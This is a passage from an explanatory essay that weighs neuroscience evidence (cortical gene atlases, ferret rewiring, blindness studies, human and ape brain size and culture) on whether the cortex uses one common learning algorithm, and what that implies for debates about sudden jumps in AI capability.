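*Single-cell multiomic human brain atlas reveals regulatory drivers of cortical regionality* (Palmer, Song and colleagues, 2026) compared nine areas of the human cortex, using tissue from six donors. For each cell nucleus, the researchers recorded which genes were active and, as an epigenetic measurement, which stretches of DNA were open for the cell to use. More than 1.7 million nuclei passed quality checks.

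They sorted these into 24 broad classes and 120 finer types. The genes that identify each broad class were much the same in all nine areas, and the proportions of some classes varied slightly. Within a class, however, gene activity differed between areas, most of all among the excitatory neurons that link parts of the cortex to each other. Primary visual cortex stood out, as it had in the neuron counts, and so did the anterior cingulate cortex, a frontal area on the brain's inner surface.

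Some of these differences could affect learning. Genes that control calcium inside neurons vary from the front of the cortex to the back, and neurons near its sensory end use different versions of several receptors than neurons further away do. Calcium and receptors both influence how synapses change with experience, so one area might learn faster or slower than another, or perhaps by a somewhat different rule.

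But most of these differences were between mature areas that had received different signals for years, so they could be effects of specialisation as well as causes. Between 5 and 15 per cent of the area-specific genes also marked the same area in the developing brain, so some differences evidently start early. The rest don't necessarily come from experience, because many genes change their activity as a brain matures. The next section covers experiments that deprive young animals of sight, which can separate cause from effect more directly.

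The canonical microcircuit is a claim about wiring, so maps of individual connections should test it better than gene activity does. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex*, published by the MICrONS project in April 2025, gives a detailed reconstruction of mouse cortex from electron microscope images. *The synaptic architecture of layer 5 thick tufted excitatory neurons* (Bodor, Schneider-Mizell and colleagues, 2025) examines the connections of one class of large neuron, also in mouse visual cortex. These studies can show how similar neighbouring visual areas are, but not whether frontal cortex has the same wiring.

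*Projection-defined modules reveal mouse motor cortex architecture* (2026) covers more of the cortex in less detail. It draws on 20,526 reconstructed neurons from across the mouse cortex and divides the motor cortex into modules according to where the neurons' axons go. Mountcastle expected areas to differ in their long-distance connections, so this kind of variety does not contradict his view.

*Towards a "canonical" agranular cortical microcircuit* (Beul and Hilgetag, 2015) describes a more direct comparison of local circuits, in which researchers used light to map how inhibitory neurons affect excitatory ones in three areas of mouse cortex. Inhibition within a layer was similar in all three areas, but inhibition between layers differed. It linked all the main layers in primary visual cortex, was missing between the upper and lower layers in the touch area, and was hardly present in motor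 cortex. Beul and Hilgetag warn that differences in cell shape might have distorted the measurements.

They also point out that the canonical microcircuit is based mostly on primary visual cortex, an atypical area with the densest neurons and clearest layers in the cortex. Yet when Beul and Hilgetag drew a circuit for rodent frontal areas that lack a clear layer 4, its loops of excitation and inhibition closely resembled those in the original simplified diagram. Cortical areas look alike only in simple diagrams, however, and researchers have not agreed on a detailed diagram even for primary visual cortex.

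### Ten computations

Marcus and colleagues wrote that after forty years researchers still had no consensus on what the canonical computation was, and little evidence that one such computation could explain the range of things the cortex does, even in simple mammals. They proposed that the cortex contains a set of different building blocks, comparable to the basic instructions of a microprocessor, which areas use in different combinations. Their provisional list had ten entries, some of which involve the basal ganglia, clusters of neurons beneath the cortex that help to select actions.

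| Computation | What it involves | Suggested location |
|---|---|---|
| Rapid perceptual classification | Recognising something at a glance | Visual system |
| Complex pattern recognition | Interpreting patterns across space and time | Sensory areas |
| Efficient coding | Learning compact representations of inputs | Sensory and other systems |
| Working memory | Holding information for a short time | Prefrontal cortex |
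| Decision making | Selecting one action among several | Prefrontal cortex, basal ganglia |
| Routing | Sending signals to different places as needed | Many areas |
| Gain control | Adjusting sensitivity to the strength of the input | Many areas |
| Sequencing | Putting events in order | Language, motor and prefrontal areas |
| Representing variables | Encoding quantities, such as a direction of movement, across many neurons | Motor and higher areas |
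| Variable binding | Linking a role to whatever fills it | Prefrontal cortex, basal ganglia and higher areas |

The lack of consensus counts somewhat against a simple common algorithm, since many able people had looked for one. But they had to infer circuits from sparse samples of neurons, which weakens this evidence. As Barsotti and colleagues note, dense reconstructions that might contain a whole microcircuit became possible only recently, and only for small parts of the mouse brain.

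Nor does a list of ten functions establish that there are ten circuits. Working memory is a good example, because a very simple model can produce it by changing one number. Take a group of neurons with activity r that excite each other with total strength w. Once the input stops, the activity follows

τ dr/dt = −r + wr

where τ is the time in which activity would fade without mutual excitation. With it, the fading time becomes τ / (1 − w). If τ is 20 milliseconds and w is 0.5, the activity fades over about 40 milliseconds, which suits an area that has to follow a changing image. If w is 0.99, it fades over two seconds, long enough to keep something briefly in mind.

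In this model, sensory and prefrontal areas have the same circuit but different connection strengths. This fits the anatomy, since neurons in frontal cortex are much more likely than those in primary sensory areas to connect back to each other. However, the model is fragile, because lowering w from 0.99 to 0.98 halves how long the memory lasts. It also has no way to select what to store or when to clear it. In some fuller models, the basal ganglia do this by opening and closing access to the memory, which requires an added mechanism that no change to w could produce.

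Variable binding is harder to explain with a change in strength. "The dog chased the cat" and "the cat chased the dog" involve the same animals and the same action, so a brain that recorded only which ideas were active could not tell them apart. To do so, a brain has to link each animal to a role, even in combinations it has never met.

Marcus and colleagues describe several ways neurons might do it. In one, patterns of activity across many neurons represent both roles and fillers as vectors, or long lists of numbers. A circuit combines each role with its filler by a kind of multiplication, written ⊗, and adds the results:

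sentence = subject ⊗ dog + object ⊗ cat

Swapping the animals gives a different total. A second circuit identifies which animal did the chasing by applying an approximate inverse of "subject" to the total, which gives a noisy version of "dog". The same synapses work for any animal, as binding requires, but they have to be quite precise, and Marcus and colleagues say it is unclear whether the brain has such connections.

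Another proposal is that activity in one prefrontal area works like an address in a computer, directing the basal ganglia to the area that holds the relevant information. A further proposal is that the brain links a role to its filler by making the neurons that represent each fire in rhythm. These mechanisms are quite different, and in 2014 the experiments needed to decide between them were still lacking.

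### Replies to the list

In 2020 Byrnes answered the ten items one by one. He suggested that every part of the cortex builds small predictive models and joins compatible ones. Working memory might simply be these models fading slowly after use. He illustrated variable binding with the sentence "You jump". One model predicts a noun, another predicts a verb, and a third predicts a noun followed by a verb whose subject is that noun, so the three fit together.

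That example avoids the hard part of the problem, which is working out which noun fills which role, because the sentence has only one noun. Byrnes has since added a warning that he wrote the reply early in his study of neuroscience and that it contains mistakes and confusions. His later argument for a simple core of intelligence still relies on a uniform cortex, so the warning weakens his particular answers more than his overall position.

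A better reply is that a general network can learn some of these computations without a dedicated part for each. Marcus and colleagues themselves mention the Neural Turing Machine, a 2014 system that joins a neural network to a separate memory. After ordinary training, it seemed to have learned procedures that require variable binding. They also describe networks with random internal wiring that can carry out several functions at once when only the output connections change. If the cortex works like this, some of the ten computations are things it learns rather than parts of its architecture.

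Marcus and colleagues thought that none of these systems went far enough. They also had a reasonable point about design, since the Neural Turing Machine's memory let it look things up by location, which is already much of what binding needs. The example shows that learning can contribute to binding, but not that learning alone is enough.

### When a difference is only a setting

Defenders of uniformity often compare the differences between areas to hyperparameters, the numbers engineers choose before training a network, such as its size or how fast it learns. On that view, if visual cortex sent its output to the muscles, it could learn to control movement, though less well than motor cortex does.

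Two areas differ only in their settings if a single procedure describes both, with different numbers in it. The smaller and larger chess networks described earlier differ in this way. AlphaGo Zero with search and AlphaGo Zero without it do not, because taking out the search removes a step. The same test applies to learning. Suppose synapses in two areas both follow the rule

change in strength = η × sender's activity × receiver's activity

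and only η, the speed of learning, differs. The areas then share a learning algorithm. If synapses in one of them also need a reward signal before they change, the rule needs another term.

A setting can change what a circuit does, though. Marcus and colleagues cite a proposed circuit that picks out the largest input at some parameter values and performs other operations at others. A simple formula with this property is

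Σxᵢ^(q+1) / Σxᵢ^q

For inputs of 1 and 3, setting q to 0 gives their average, 2. Setting q to 3 gives 82/28, or about 2.9, close to the larger input. A neuroscientist who found averaging in one area and selection of the largest input in another might reasonably suspect two algorithms, even though both areas use the same formula with different exponents.

It is also easy to overstate how alike the areas are, because any difference can be described as a difference in settings if enough settings are allowed. A spreadsheet and a chess program can be described as different settings of the switches in a computer's memory, but they are still different programs. One useful measure of similarity is how many settings must change to turn one area into another. If a dozen are enough, an engineer who knew the common algorithm could find the right values by trial and error, and one discovery might bring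 a large advance. If each area depends on thousands of specific connections laid down by genes, the engineer would have much more to discover, and the many-parts view would be closer to the truth.

Anatomy cannot show how many numbers are needed. The weak inhibition between layers in mouse motor cortex could be a single connection strength set close to zero, or it could mean that motor cortex skips a step that visual cortex performs. Choosing between these explanations requires knowing what the inhibition contributes to the computation.

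Tissue that looks similar can also contain different circuits. Marcus and colleagues suggest that neurons with the same shape, in the same layer, might carry different molecular tags that guide the last stage of wiring. Palmer and colleagues found that the area-specific genes in several cell classes included many involved in guiding neurons' connections. This is compatible with the suggestion, but gene activity does not show which neurons connect to which. Even a complete wiring diagram would not show the rule by which the synapses change.

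Plebe thinks the cortex is uniform enough to justify looking for a common core, but that no proposal so far has explained how such a regular structure supports so many functions. In his view, most proposals describe the adult circuit and neglect how it develops in response to its inputs. If the areas share a way of developing, they could end up quite different and still be products of one learning process. That makes Mountcastle's idea more plausible, but it also means that comparing adult tissue can do little to confirm or refute it. A better test is to give a young area of cortex a different input and see how it develops.

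## Ferrets and blind people: what cortex does with a different input

Ferrets suit this kind of test because their brains are so immature at birth. A day later, the axons that will carry signals from the thalamus to the cortex are still just beneath it. Starting in the late 1980s, the neuroscientist Mriganka Sur and his co-workers took advantage of this immaturity to redirect signals from the eyes to auditory cortex.

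### Leading the eyes to auditory cortex

In a normal ferret, axons from the retina run to the visual part of the thalamus, which relays their signals to primary visual cortex. Other axons from the retina run to the superior colliculus, in the midbrain. Signals from the ears go to a separate auditory part of the thalamus, which relays them to primary auditory cortex.

The researchers destroyed the superior colliculus in newborn ferrets and cut the auditory thalamus off from its usual input. Retinal axons then grew into the auditory thalamus, which still sent fibres to auditory cortex. The auditory cortex therefore developed with signals from the eyes, although nobody had operated on it.

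*Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex* (Sharma, Angelucci and Sur, 2000) examined the result in adult animals. Most neurons in primary visual cortex respond best to edges or stripes at a particular angle, and neighbouring neurons usually prefer similar angles. At points called pinwheel centres, patches for all the different angles meet like slices of a pie.

The team showed the ferrets moving stripes at various angles and recorded small changes in the light their cortex reflected, which reveal where neurons are active. Auditory cortex did not respond in two normal ferrets, but in four rewired ferrets it contained a map of angles with pinwheels.

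| Measure | Normal visual cortex | Rewired auditory cortex | Normal auditory cortex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinwheel centres per square millimetre | 4.5 | 1.1 | No visual map |
| Average response of a neuron to stripes (spikes per second) | 14.2 | 13.7 | Not measured |
| Clusters of neurons connected to one spot | 12 | 12 | 4 |

Single neurons in the rewired cortex were as selective for angle as those in visual cortex. The new input had evidently changed the local wiring too. When the researchers injected a tracer at one spot, the neurons connected to it formed about twelve clusters, as in visual cortex, and these tended to lie where neurons preferred the same angle.

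The map was cruder than a normal one, however, with about a quarter as many pinwheel centres and larger, less regular patches. Neurons in rewired cortex also respond to larger parts of the visual field than those in visual cortex do. Sharma and colleagues took the differences in the maps and connections as a sign of limits to what input can change. But the rewired cortex also received different signals, because most of its retinal input came from a different class of cells from those that mainly supply visual cortex. Nobody knows how much of the shortfall is due to the cortex and how much to the input.

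### How the ferrets treated light

The ferrets might be unable to use a map of angles, or they might mistake flashes of light for noises. To find out, Sur's group rewired some ferrets on only one side of the brain. Each side of the brain receives signals from the opposite half of the visual field, so these ferrets saw one half normally and could see the other only through the rewired pathway.

The researchers trained the ferrets to go to one reward spout after a light in the normal half and to another after a sound. When they then presented a light in the rewired half, the ferrets went to the light spout. If the animals had taken the light for a sound, they should have gone to the sound spout.

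The test shows how ferrets classify a signal, not what it feels like, so it doesn't establish the conclusion in Mind Hacks' *Lightning is always seen, thunder always heard* (2006) that animals experience light as visual wherever in the brain the signals first arrive. The ferrets had also grown up with both pathways. Whenever a ferret turned its head, a lamp could pass from one half of its view to the other, so its brain had many chances to learn that the two kinds of signal go together. The neuroscientist Nicholas Swindale, quoted in the post, asked whether the difference between seeing and hearing might result from a "general purpose learning algorithm" working on different inputs. The ferrets' behaviour is what we would expect if he was right, but there could be other explanations.

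The researchers also checked which part of the brain the animals were using to respond to light. Destroying the normal visual part of the thalamus on the rewired side had no significant effect on responses to light in the rewired half. Destroying the rewired auditory cortex mostly eliminated those responses but left responses to sound intact. The ferrets could also use the rewired pathway to tell coarse stripes from finer ones, although their vision was less sharp than normal. *Surgically created neural pathways mediate visual pattern discrimination* found that a similar pathway through the auditory thalamus could guide visual behaviour in hamsters.

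These experiments are strong evidence that genes do not build auditory cortex for sound alone, but weaker evidence that it learns by the same algorithm as visual cortex. Many quite different learning algorithms develop units tuned to the angle of edges when trained on images, so the two areas could become selective for angle through different algorithms. Normal auditory cortex also receives some visual input. *Visual influences on ferret auditory cortex* reports that some neurons there respond to light in ordinary ferrets, and *Visual Influences on Auditory Behavioral, Neural, and Perceptual Processes* describes connections from the animals' visual areas. This input was too weak to appear in the images from the two normal ferrets, but the rewired cortex may have had some capacity for vision to build on.

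### Cell types after the loss of the eyes

Another way to find out how much an area depends on an input is to remove that input. In *Whole-cortex in situ sequencing reveals input-dependent area identity*, Chen, Fischer and colleagues (2024) did this in mice. They used BARseq, which measures gene activity in brain slices while recording each cell's location, to measure 104 genes in 10.3 million cells from nine hemispheres. About 4.2 million of these cells were cortical neurons.

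The researchers sorted excitatory neurons into fine types. In the first brain they studied, a typical type appeared in six to twelve of 37 areas, and no type was confined to one area. But the mix of types was distinctive enough that a program given only the mix in a small block of cortex named the right area 69 per cent of the time. It was right 75 per cent of the time with the block's gene activity, and 8 per cent with shuffled data.

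Next they removed both eyes from four mice a day after birth and compared their brains at four weeks with those of four sighted littermates. The proportions of 16 types of neuron changed in primary visual cortex, though no type appeared or disappeared. From the mix of neurons in that area, a program could tell blinded from sighted mice with a score of 0.90, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In most other areas it did no better than chance. The mix in primary visual cortex had become more like that of neighbouring visual areas.

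Input therefore causes some of the difference between adult areas. But most of the difference remained in the blinded mice, since a program could identify primary visual cortex as reliably in them as in the sighted mice.

Areas may still depend on their connections to develop, even though these differences survive. Chen and colleagues cite an experiment in which other researchers used a genetic method to remove the fibres running from the thalamus to the cortex, and the distinction between primary and secondary visual areas vanished. The mice without eyes still had those fibres, along with whatever activity the thalamus generated by itself. It seems that the physical connection to the thalamus establishes the area, and signals from the eyes then make it more distinct. The mix of cell types is only indirect evidence about how an area learns, for the same reason that neuron counts are.

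### Visual cortex in people born blind

In people blind from birth, a large part of the brain develops without its usual input. More than a third of the primate cortex takes part in vision, according to *Functional reorganization of the visual cortex in blindness* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a review of how the visual cortex is connected in blind people. Brain scans show activity in the visual cortex when blind people read Braille, listen to sounds or follow speech.

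Much of the activity in blind people's visual cortex suggests that each area does roughly the same task as in sighted people, but with input from a different sense. An area that normally responds to moving images responds to moving sounds and to movement across the skin. Areas that normally respond to pictures of faces or scenes become active when a blind person explores models of them by touch.

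Language and mathematics are harder to explain this way. *Evidence from Blindness for a Cognitively Pluripotent Cortex*, a 2017 review, uses "pluripotent" for the idea that young cortex can take on a very wide range of mental functions. It reports that visual cortex in blind people becomes sensitive to the grammar of spoken sentences and the difficulty of equations. Xiao and colleagues describe work in which blind people with stronger responses in visual cortex also did better on tasks involving grammar.

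A correlation like that does not show that visual cortex helps perform the task. Researchers have tested this with transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS), in which a magnetic pulse through the skull briefly disrupts the tissue below. Pulses over the back of the head doubled the number of errors blind people made reading Braille, compared with pulses into the air. In another experiment, stimulation over primary visual cortex impaired blind people's ability to process the meaning of words.

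These results suggest that visual cortex contributes to both tasks, but Makin and Krakauer (2023) give reasons to doubt this in *Against cortical reorganisation*. In the Braille experiment, pulses over the back of the head disrupted reading more than pulses over the area that controls and senses the reading hand, which is odd if visual cortex was only helping with touch. The second experiment raises the possibility that the Braille errors came from trouble with language rather than touch. Repeated pulses also affect tissue beyond the spot researchers target. Makin and Krakauer think there is still no conclusive evidence that primary visual cortex itself supports these abilities.

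### The case against reorganisation

The doubts about TMS are part of a broader argument. Makin and Krakauer accept that experience can strengthen or weaken connections. They deny that it can give a piece of cortex a different job, even early in life. Before they would call a change "reorganisation", they require that an area

- receive an input it does not normally have;
- perform a computation it does not normally perform;
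- use both in a way that affects behaviour.

The rewired ferrets come closest to meeting this standard. Surgeons had to supply the new input, but the ferrets' auditory cortex then developed a map of angles. However, the behavioural test only required the ferrets to notice a light and distinguish it from a sound, which an animal can do without perceiving angles. Makin and Krakauer conclude that the auditory cortex was using a general signal-detecting ability on a new source.

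This is a fair criticism of the light-or-sound test, but the ferrets could also tell stripes of different widths apart, which takes more than noticing that a light is on. That test varied the stripes' width rather than their angle, though, so it doesn't show that the animals used the map.

Makin and Krakauer propose that the loss of sight amplifies inputs that visual cortex already had. Anatomical work on animals makes this plausible. *Unidirectional monosynaptic connections from auditory areas to the primary visual cortex* describes direct but sparse fibres between these areas in sighted marmosets. After injections of tracer into visual cortex, auditory areas contained at most 0.75 per cent of the labelled neurons. *Pathways of Cross-Modal Access to the Visual Cortex in Late Blindness* used magnetic recordings to time the response to sound in people who had lost their sight later in life.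 Auditory cortex responded after 38 milliseconds and visual cortex 11 to 15 milliseconds after that, which is quick enough for a direct connection.

Some animals born or made blind may even grow new connections. *Sensitive and critical periods in visual sensory deprivation* describes blind opossums whose visual cortex received fibres from the parts of the thalamus that handle hearing and touch. If blind people also have such fibres, the requirement of a new input would be easier to meet, but the other two requirements would remain.

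Deaf cats have so far provided better evidence than TMS about what a cortical area does, because researchers can temporarily switch off a small piece of a cat's cortex by cooling it. Some deaf cats are better than hearing cats at locating things at the edge of their view. They lost this advantage when researchers cooled an auditory area that normally helps to locate sounds, but the same cooling did not affect the vision of hearing cats. Cooling primary auditory cortex had no significant effect on vision in either group. In another experiment, cooling a visual area abolished visual orienting in both deaf and hearing cats, so auditory cortex could not replace it. The auditory area for locating sounds had apparently come to help locate things by sight, as one would expect if it had always been able to process location in general.

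Perhaps Makin and Krakauer's most striking evidence comes from children born with dense cataracts. Surgeons have restored sight to some of them as late as age twelve. These children could see something immediately, and were even susceptible to visual illusions that depend on perspective. If their visual cortex had switched to processing language or touch, it should have needed time to switch back before they could see. But cataracts let some blurred light through, which might have kept the visual circuits working. Makin and Krakauer respond by citing a study in which fish developed working visual circuits without any neural activity, but fish have no neocortex, so this response is not very strong.

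### The defenders' reply

Saccone, Tian and Bedny (2024) draw the opposite conclusion from evidence about blind people in *Developing cortex is functionally pluripotent*. Researchers who share their view rely heavily on language and mathematics because these seem so remote from vision. An area that locates things by sight might easily locate them by sound, but it is much less obvious why it would have a latent ability for grammar.

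In response to Makin and Krakauer, Xiao and colleagues argue that amplifying an existing input does not seem sufficient to explain why visual cortex responds more to some sentences than others, or more to hard equations than easy ones. Amplification would explain greater activity, but not why the activity depends on grammar. This is a good objection, but if language areas already send signals to visual cortex, those signals could carry the effects of grammar, and visual cortex would appear sensitive to grammar without analysing it.

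The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Xiao and colleagues call the three requirements reasonable for reorganisation in the strict sense. They still use the word more broadly, to mean that blindness changes when visual areas become active and which other areas they work with, without assuming that those areas perform new computations.

Their review of connectivity contains evidence for both sides. Scans of blind people at rest show much of the normal layout of visual cortex. Even in people born without eyes, activity rises and falls together in places that would represent the same part of the visual field. But visual cortex in blind people is more closely coupled with the networks for language and for the control of attention and planning. The fine layout seems not to need vision, but the coupling with distant areas depends on it.

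Tian and colleagues (2024) compared 475 sighted infants with 30 blind and 50 sighted adults, and found that the connections of secondary visual areas in infants looked more like those of blind adults. This suggests that the strong coupling with frontal areas is partly present in everyone from birth, and that sight later weakens it. However, the balance between the left and right sides in infants' connections resembled that of sighted adults, and blindness changed it, possibly because visual cortex had become involved in language.

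The infant result supports Makin and Krakauer's claim about inputs, because blindness does not create the link to frontal areas. It also supports the defenders' claim about flexibility, because an area that starts out with both kinds of connection could plausibly develop in either direction.

If young cortex is especially flexible, people born blind should differ from those who lose their sight as adults. *Neuroplasticity*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, describes large-scale changes of this kind as limited to people who lacked a sense from birth. The evidence in Xiao and colleagues is more mixed. Responses to speech and mathematics are stronger in people born blind, but in people who went blind later, an area that normally processes faces can come to process the identity of voices.

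### What a change of input can tell us

The ferret experiment is strong evidence against the view that each area of the cortex is built for one sense. The rewired auditory cortex developed a map of angles and guided the animal to the right spout. If it had been built only for hearing, it might have fired at random when light reached the eye, but it would not have done either of these things.

The results do much less to separate two other explanations, because both predict that auditory cortex should learn to process light. The first is that all areas of the cortex run a common learning algorithm, which is the stronger reading of Mountcastle's hypothesis. The second is that the cortex contains several algorithms, each broad enough to serve more than one sense.

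Makin and Krakauer unintentionally show how close these explanations are. To argue that auditory cortex did not acquire a new computation, they quote the ferret researchers' own suggestion that primary sensory areas "perform certain similar, stereotypical operations" whichever sense supplies the input. But a believer in a common algorithm would agree, and would add that the areas have nothing new to acquire because they already share the algorithm.

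In deaf cats, an area that normally locates sounds took up locating sights. This could be because cortical areas have broad but distinct abilities, but the area's connections could also explain it. Areas keep most of their long-distance connections when a sense is missing, and an area that sends its output to the parts of the brain that turn the head might end up dealing with location whatever algorithm it runs.

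Language in primary visual cortex would be stronger evidence against the several-algorithm explanation, which gives little reason to expect it there, but the causal evidence is weakest for this case. The effects of brain damage early in life are some evidence against complete flexibility. When a stroke around the time of birth destroys language areas on the left, language tends to move to the matching areas on the right, which already contribute to it in most people. Many of these children never fully recover other abilities, even though they still have plenty of healthy cortex.

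The ferret result also supports only part of the missing-algorithm view. Primary auditory and primary visual cortex are both early sensory areas, with a prominent layer 4 and similar connections from the thalamus. If they share a learning algorithm, an engineer who discovered it would have a good way to learn from sights and sounds. A jump to broad capability would require an algorithm that also handles planning and reasoning. Makin and Krakauer note that nobody knows whether the experiment would have worked if the signals from the eyes had gone to prefrontal cortex.

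## Human and chimpanzee brains: size, culture and innate guidance

The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated about six million years ago, which is recent compared with the more than half a billion years that animals have had nervous systems. The parts of the two genomes that can be aligned differ at just over 1% of positions. Yet humans have built telescopes and power stations, while chimpanzees use stones to crack nuts. Yudkowsky and others see this as an example of a sudden jump in capability. On this view, if a small change to an ape's brain had such large effects, a small change to an AI system might too.

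The lesson for AI depends on what sets humans apart from chimpanzees. Humans may simply have more cortex. They may owe most of their success to knowledge that builds up over generations through language. Or evolution may have altered the parts of the brain outside the cortex that guide what the cortex learns.

### A scaled-up primate brain

Biologists long stressed that humans have large brains for their bodies, about seven times the size expected for a mammal and three times that expected for a primate. By that measure capuchin monkeys should outperform gorillas, but they don't. In a chapter of *In the Light of Evolution* (2013), the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel argues that the number of neurons matters more. Her laboratory estimates that number by breaking brain tissue down into a liquid suspension of cell nuclei and counting the nuclei in samples.

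The counts show that the rule relating brain size to number of neurons differs between groups of mammals. Ten times as many neurons make a rodent brain about 35 times as large, because the neurons are bigger too, but a primate brain only 10 or 11 times as large. A rodent brain as heavy as a human's, 1.5 kilograms, would contain about 12 billion neurons. The human brain has 86 billion, about what the primate rule predicts, so Herculano-Houzel calls it a scaled-up primate brain. The same rule predicts 28 billion for a chimpanzee.

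*The elephant brain in numbers* puts the chimpanzee cortex at about 8 billion neurons. *The uniqueness of the human brain* gives 16 billion for the human cortex, but the three studies it compares found averages of 10.2, 16.5 and 21 billion. The human cortex therefore has between about 1.3 and 2.6 times as many neurons as the chimpanzee's.

In other respects, human and chimpanzee brains look alike. *Unraveling mechanisms of human brain evolution* reports that humans and other great apes have the same cortical layers, with the same proportions of cell types. The front part of the cortex, which people often credit with human reasoning, holds about 8 per cent of cortical neurons in both humans and other primates, according to *No relative expansion of the number of prefrontal neurons* (2016).

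Extra size may also have been easy for evolution to produce, since it could come from adjusting an existing process of development. If the cells that give rise to cortical neurons divided one more time early in development, the final number of neurons could double. *A Connectomic Hypothesis for the Hominization of the Brain* suggests that small changes in gene regulation lengthened growth before birth and so enlarged the brain.

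### Is size enough?

If size explains the human advantage, one design can go from modest to very broad ability by growing, as the scaling view holds. One reason to doubt that size is the explanation is that neuron counts vary widely among people. In each of the three human studies, the highest count was at least about double the lowest, a spread as large as the average difference between humans and chimpanzees. One study found people with as few as 7.2 billion cortical neurons, slightly below the chimpanzee estimate, and nobody thinks their mental abilities are like a chimpanzee's. The comparison is rough because counting methods differ.

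Tests of other animals raise a similar problem. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012) gave macaques and baboons a set of tasks designed for apes and children, and the monkeys' results were largely comparable to those of apes (*Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*). Macaques and baboons have only 1 to 3 billion cortical neurons. Ravens also did about as well as apes, according to *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills*. Either extra neurons bring little benefit over this range, or the tasks are too simple to show the benefit.

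Extinct relatives of humans show how size changed over time. Herculano-Houzel estimated their neurons from the volume of their skulls.

| Group | Estimated neurons in the whole brain |
|---|---|
| *Australopithecus* and *Paranthropus* | 27–35 billion |
| Early *Homo* species | 50–60 billion |
| *Homo erectus* | 62 billion |
| *Homo heidelbergensis* and Neanderthals | 76–90 billion |
| Modern humans | 86 billion |

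Our ancestors' brains gained neurons over millions of years, but most of the growth in technology has come in the last few thousand. Neanderthals had about as many neurons as people do now and never farmed or wrote. A large brain may have been necessary for science, but it can't explain why technology grew so recently.

Herculano-Houzel suggests that cooking let the human brain grow by removing a limit on energy. Every billion neurons uses about 6 kilocalories a day, so an ape that gained 60 billion would have to find another 360, which is hard on a raw diet. In AI, the equivalent of cooking would be a sudden fall in the price of computing power. In reply to the argument from brain size, AI Impacts says roughly that if more hardware brings outsized gains, developers will already be using a great deal of it, so a jump would require a sudden opportunity to use more.

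### What young children and apes can do

In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) tested whether humans have greater general intelligence than apes or mainly a talent for learning from each other. If the difference is general, children should outperform apes by a similar margin on every kind of task. If it is social, at some age they should outperform apes only on social tasks.

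The team gave 16 tasks to 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The physical tasks included following a hidden reward, comparing quantities and choosing a tool that works. The social tasks included copying a solution, understanding a pointing gesture and working out what someone was trying to do.

| Correct responses | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
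| Physical tasks | about 68% | about 68% | about 59% |
| Social tasks | about 74% | 33–36% | 33–36% |

Chimpanzees beat the children at tracking a reward that changed places, at combining quantities and at using a stick to reach something. The children were better at judging causes before they acted.

This is good evidence that humans do not start out more able in every area, but it is weaker evidence about how well each species learns. The chimpanzees were ten years old on average, so they had had much longer than the children to learn about objects. The social tasks also required apes to understand a human experimenter, and the children had been using language for about a year.

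In *Differences in the Early Cognitive Development of Children and Great Apes*, Wobber, Herrmann and colleagues (2014) avoided the difference in age by comparing children with chimpanzees and bonobos, all between two and four years old. At two, children and apes did equally well on physical tasks, but children already did better on social ones. By four, the children did better on both, while the apes' physical skills had not changed. The children's early social skills may have let them learn about the physical world from adults. But a larger brain that keeps improving for longer would produce the same pattern, so the study does not rule out a general advantage.

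The social difference between humans and chimpanzees is also a matter of degree. *Old and New Approaches to Animal Cognition* describes experiments in which chimpanzees looked towards the place where a person wrongly believed an object was hidden, as if they expected the person to search there.

### Knowledge that builds up

Small differences in social learning could matter a great deal over many generations. Suppose each learner copies a skill correctly with probability p, and the skill disappears at the first failure. On average, the first failure comes at the 10th learner if p is 0.90, the 20th if p is 0.95, and the 100th if p is 0.99, following the formula 1/(1 − p). A group of slightly better imitators could therefore keep far more of its discoveries. Richard Ngo uses this reasoning in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* to suggest that culture might become useful quite abruptly as a species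 improves.

The calculation covers one skill at a time. As a commenter on Ngo's essay objected, catching a fish is easier to teach than building a house, so different skills would pass the threshold at different times. The number of skills a group can keep might then grow smoothly. Ngo agreed this was a good point, but thought accurate copying would matter more when some skills depend on others.

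Experiments on how culture accumulates have given somewhat unclear results. In *Identification of the social and cognitive processes underlying human cumulative culture*, Dean, Kendal and colleagues gave groups of children, chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys a puzzle box with three stages, each with a better reward. Many of the children reached the higher stages, but only a few of the chimpanzees and monkeys got past the first. The children's success was associated with teaching, imitation and sharing. But in *Skills and motivations underlying children's cumulative cultural learning*, Reindl, Gwillians and colleagues (2020) gave the box to children without any social support and found that they could still reach the last stage. The puzzle-box experiment therefore does not show culture producing something that one child could not have worked out alone, as it did with mathematics and metalworking.

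The best evidence for the role of culture in human capability is historical. People living 30,000 years ago had brains like ours but no writing, cities or physics, so a larger cortex can't explain why these developed later.

If culture explains most of the human advantage, there is less reason to expect AI to repeat the jump. Quintin Pope argues in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* that the human jump had causes specific to evolution. Nearly everything an animal learns is lost when it dies, so its descendants inherit little beyond its genes. Humans escaped this limit through culture, but developers already train AI systems on what earlier generations wrote. On this view, AI received much of the benefit of culture at the start.

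The reply *We don't understand what happened with culture enough* questions the history behind this argument. Modern humans learn far more from their elders than chimpanzees do, but that doesn't show that this capacity started the change. Something else could have made culture worthwhile first, and evolution could then have favoured children who learned from it well. This objection wouldn't undermine Pope's point about what AI already has, but it makes it harder to say which missing ingredient might still cause a jump.

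### What evolution was selecting for

Christiano's reply to the evolutionary argument applies whichever change mattered. In a passage that Ngo quotes, he points out that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for science, technology or the ability to accumulate culture. A simple change might therefore have made them much better at these things, just as a runner who has never swum might improve quickly at swimming after a few lessons. Natural selection also favours whatever helps an individual reproduce now, even if another trait would help the whole species thousands of years later. But AI developers aim directly at usefulness, so Christiano expects them to find the easy improvements as they go along.

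AI Impacts similarly says it is unclear whether early humans were far ahead of their relatives in short-term physical and social success. It also argues that evolution could probably have produced human-like but somewhat less capable animals with chimpanzee-sized brains if it had been selecting for what humans are good at.

Ngo thinks this argument is plausible but far from convincing. He offers three possible main reasons why other animals lack advanced culture, and gives a probability for each. It may be of little use to them until their other abilities improve (40 per cent), selection may not favour it directly (45 per cent), or it may be too complex for them to acquire (15 per cent). Only the second fits Christiano's argument well. If culture is useless below some level of general ability, usefulness rises sharply at that level, so a developer who aims at usefulness would still see a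 jump.

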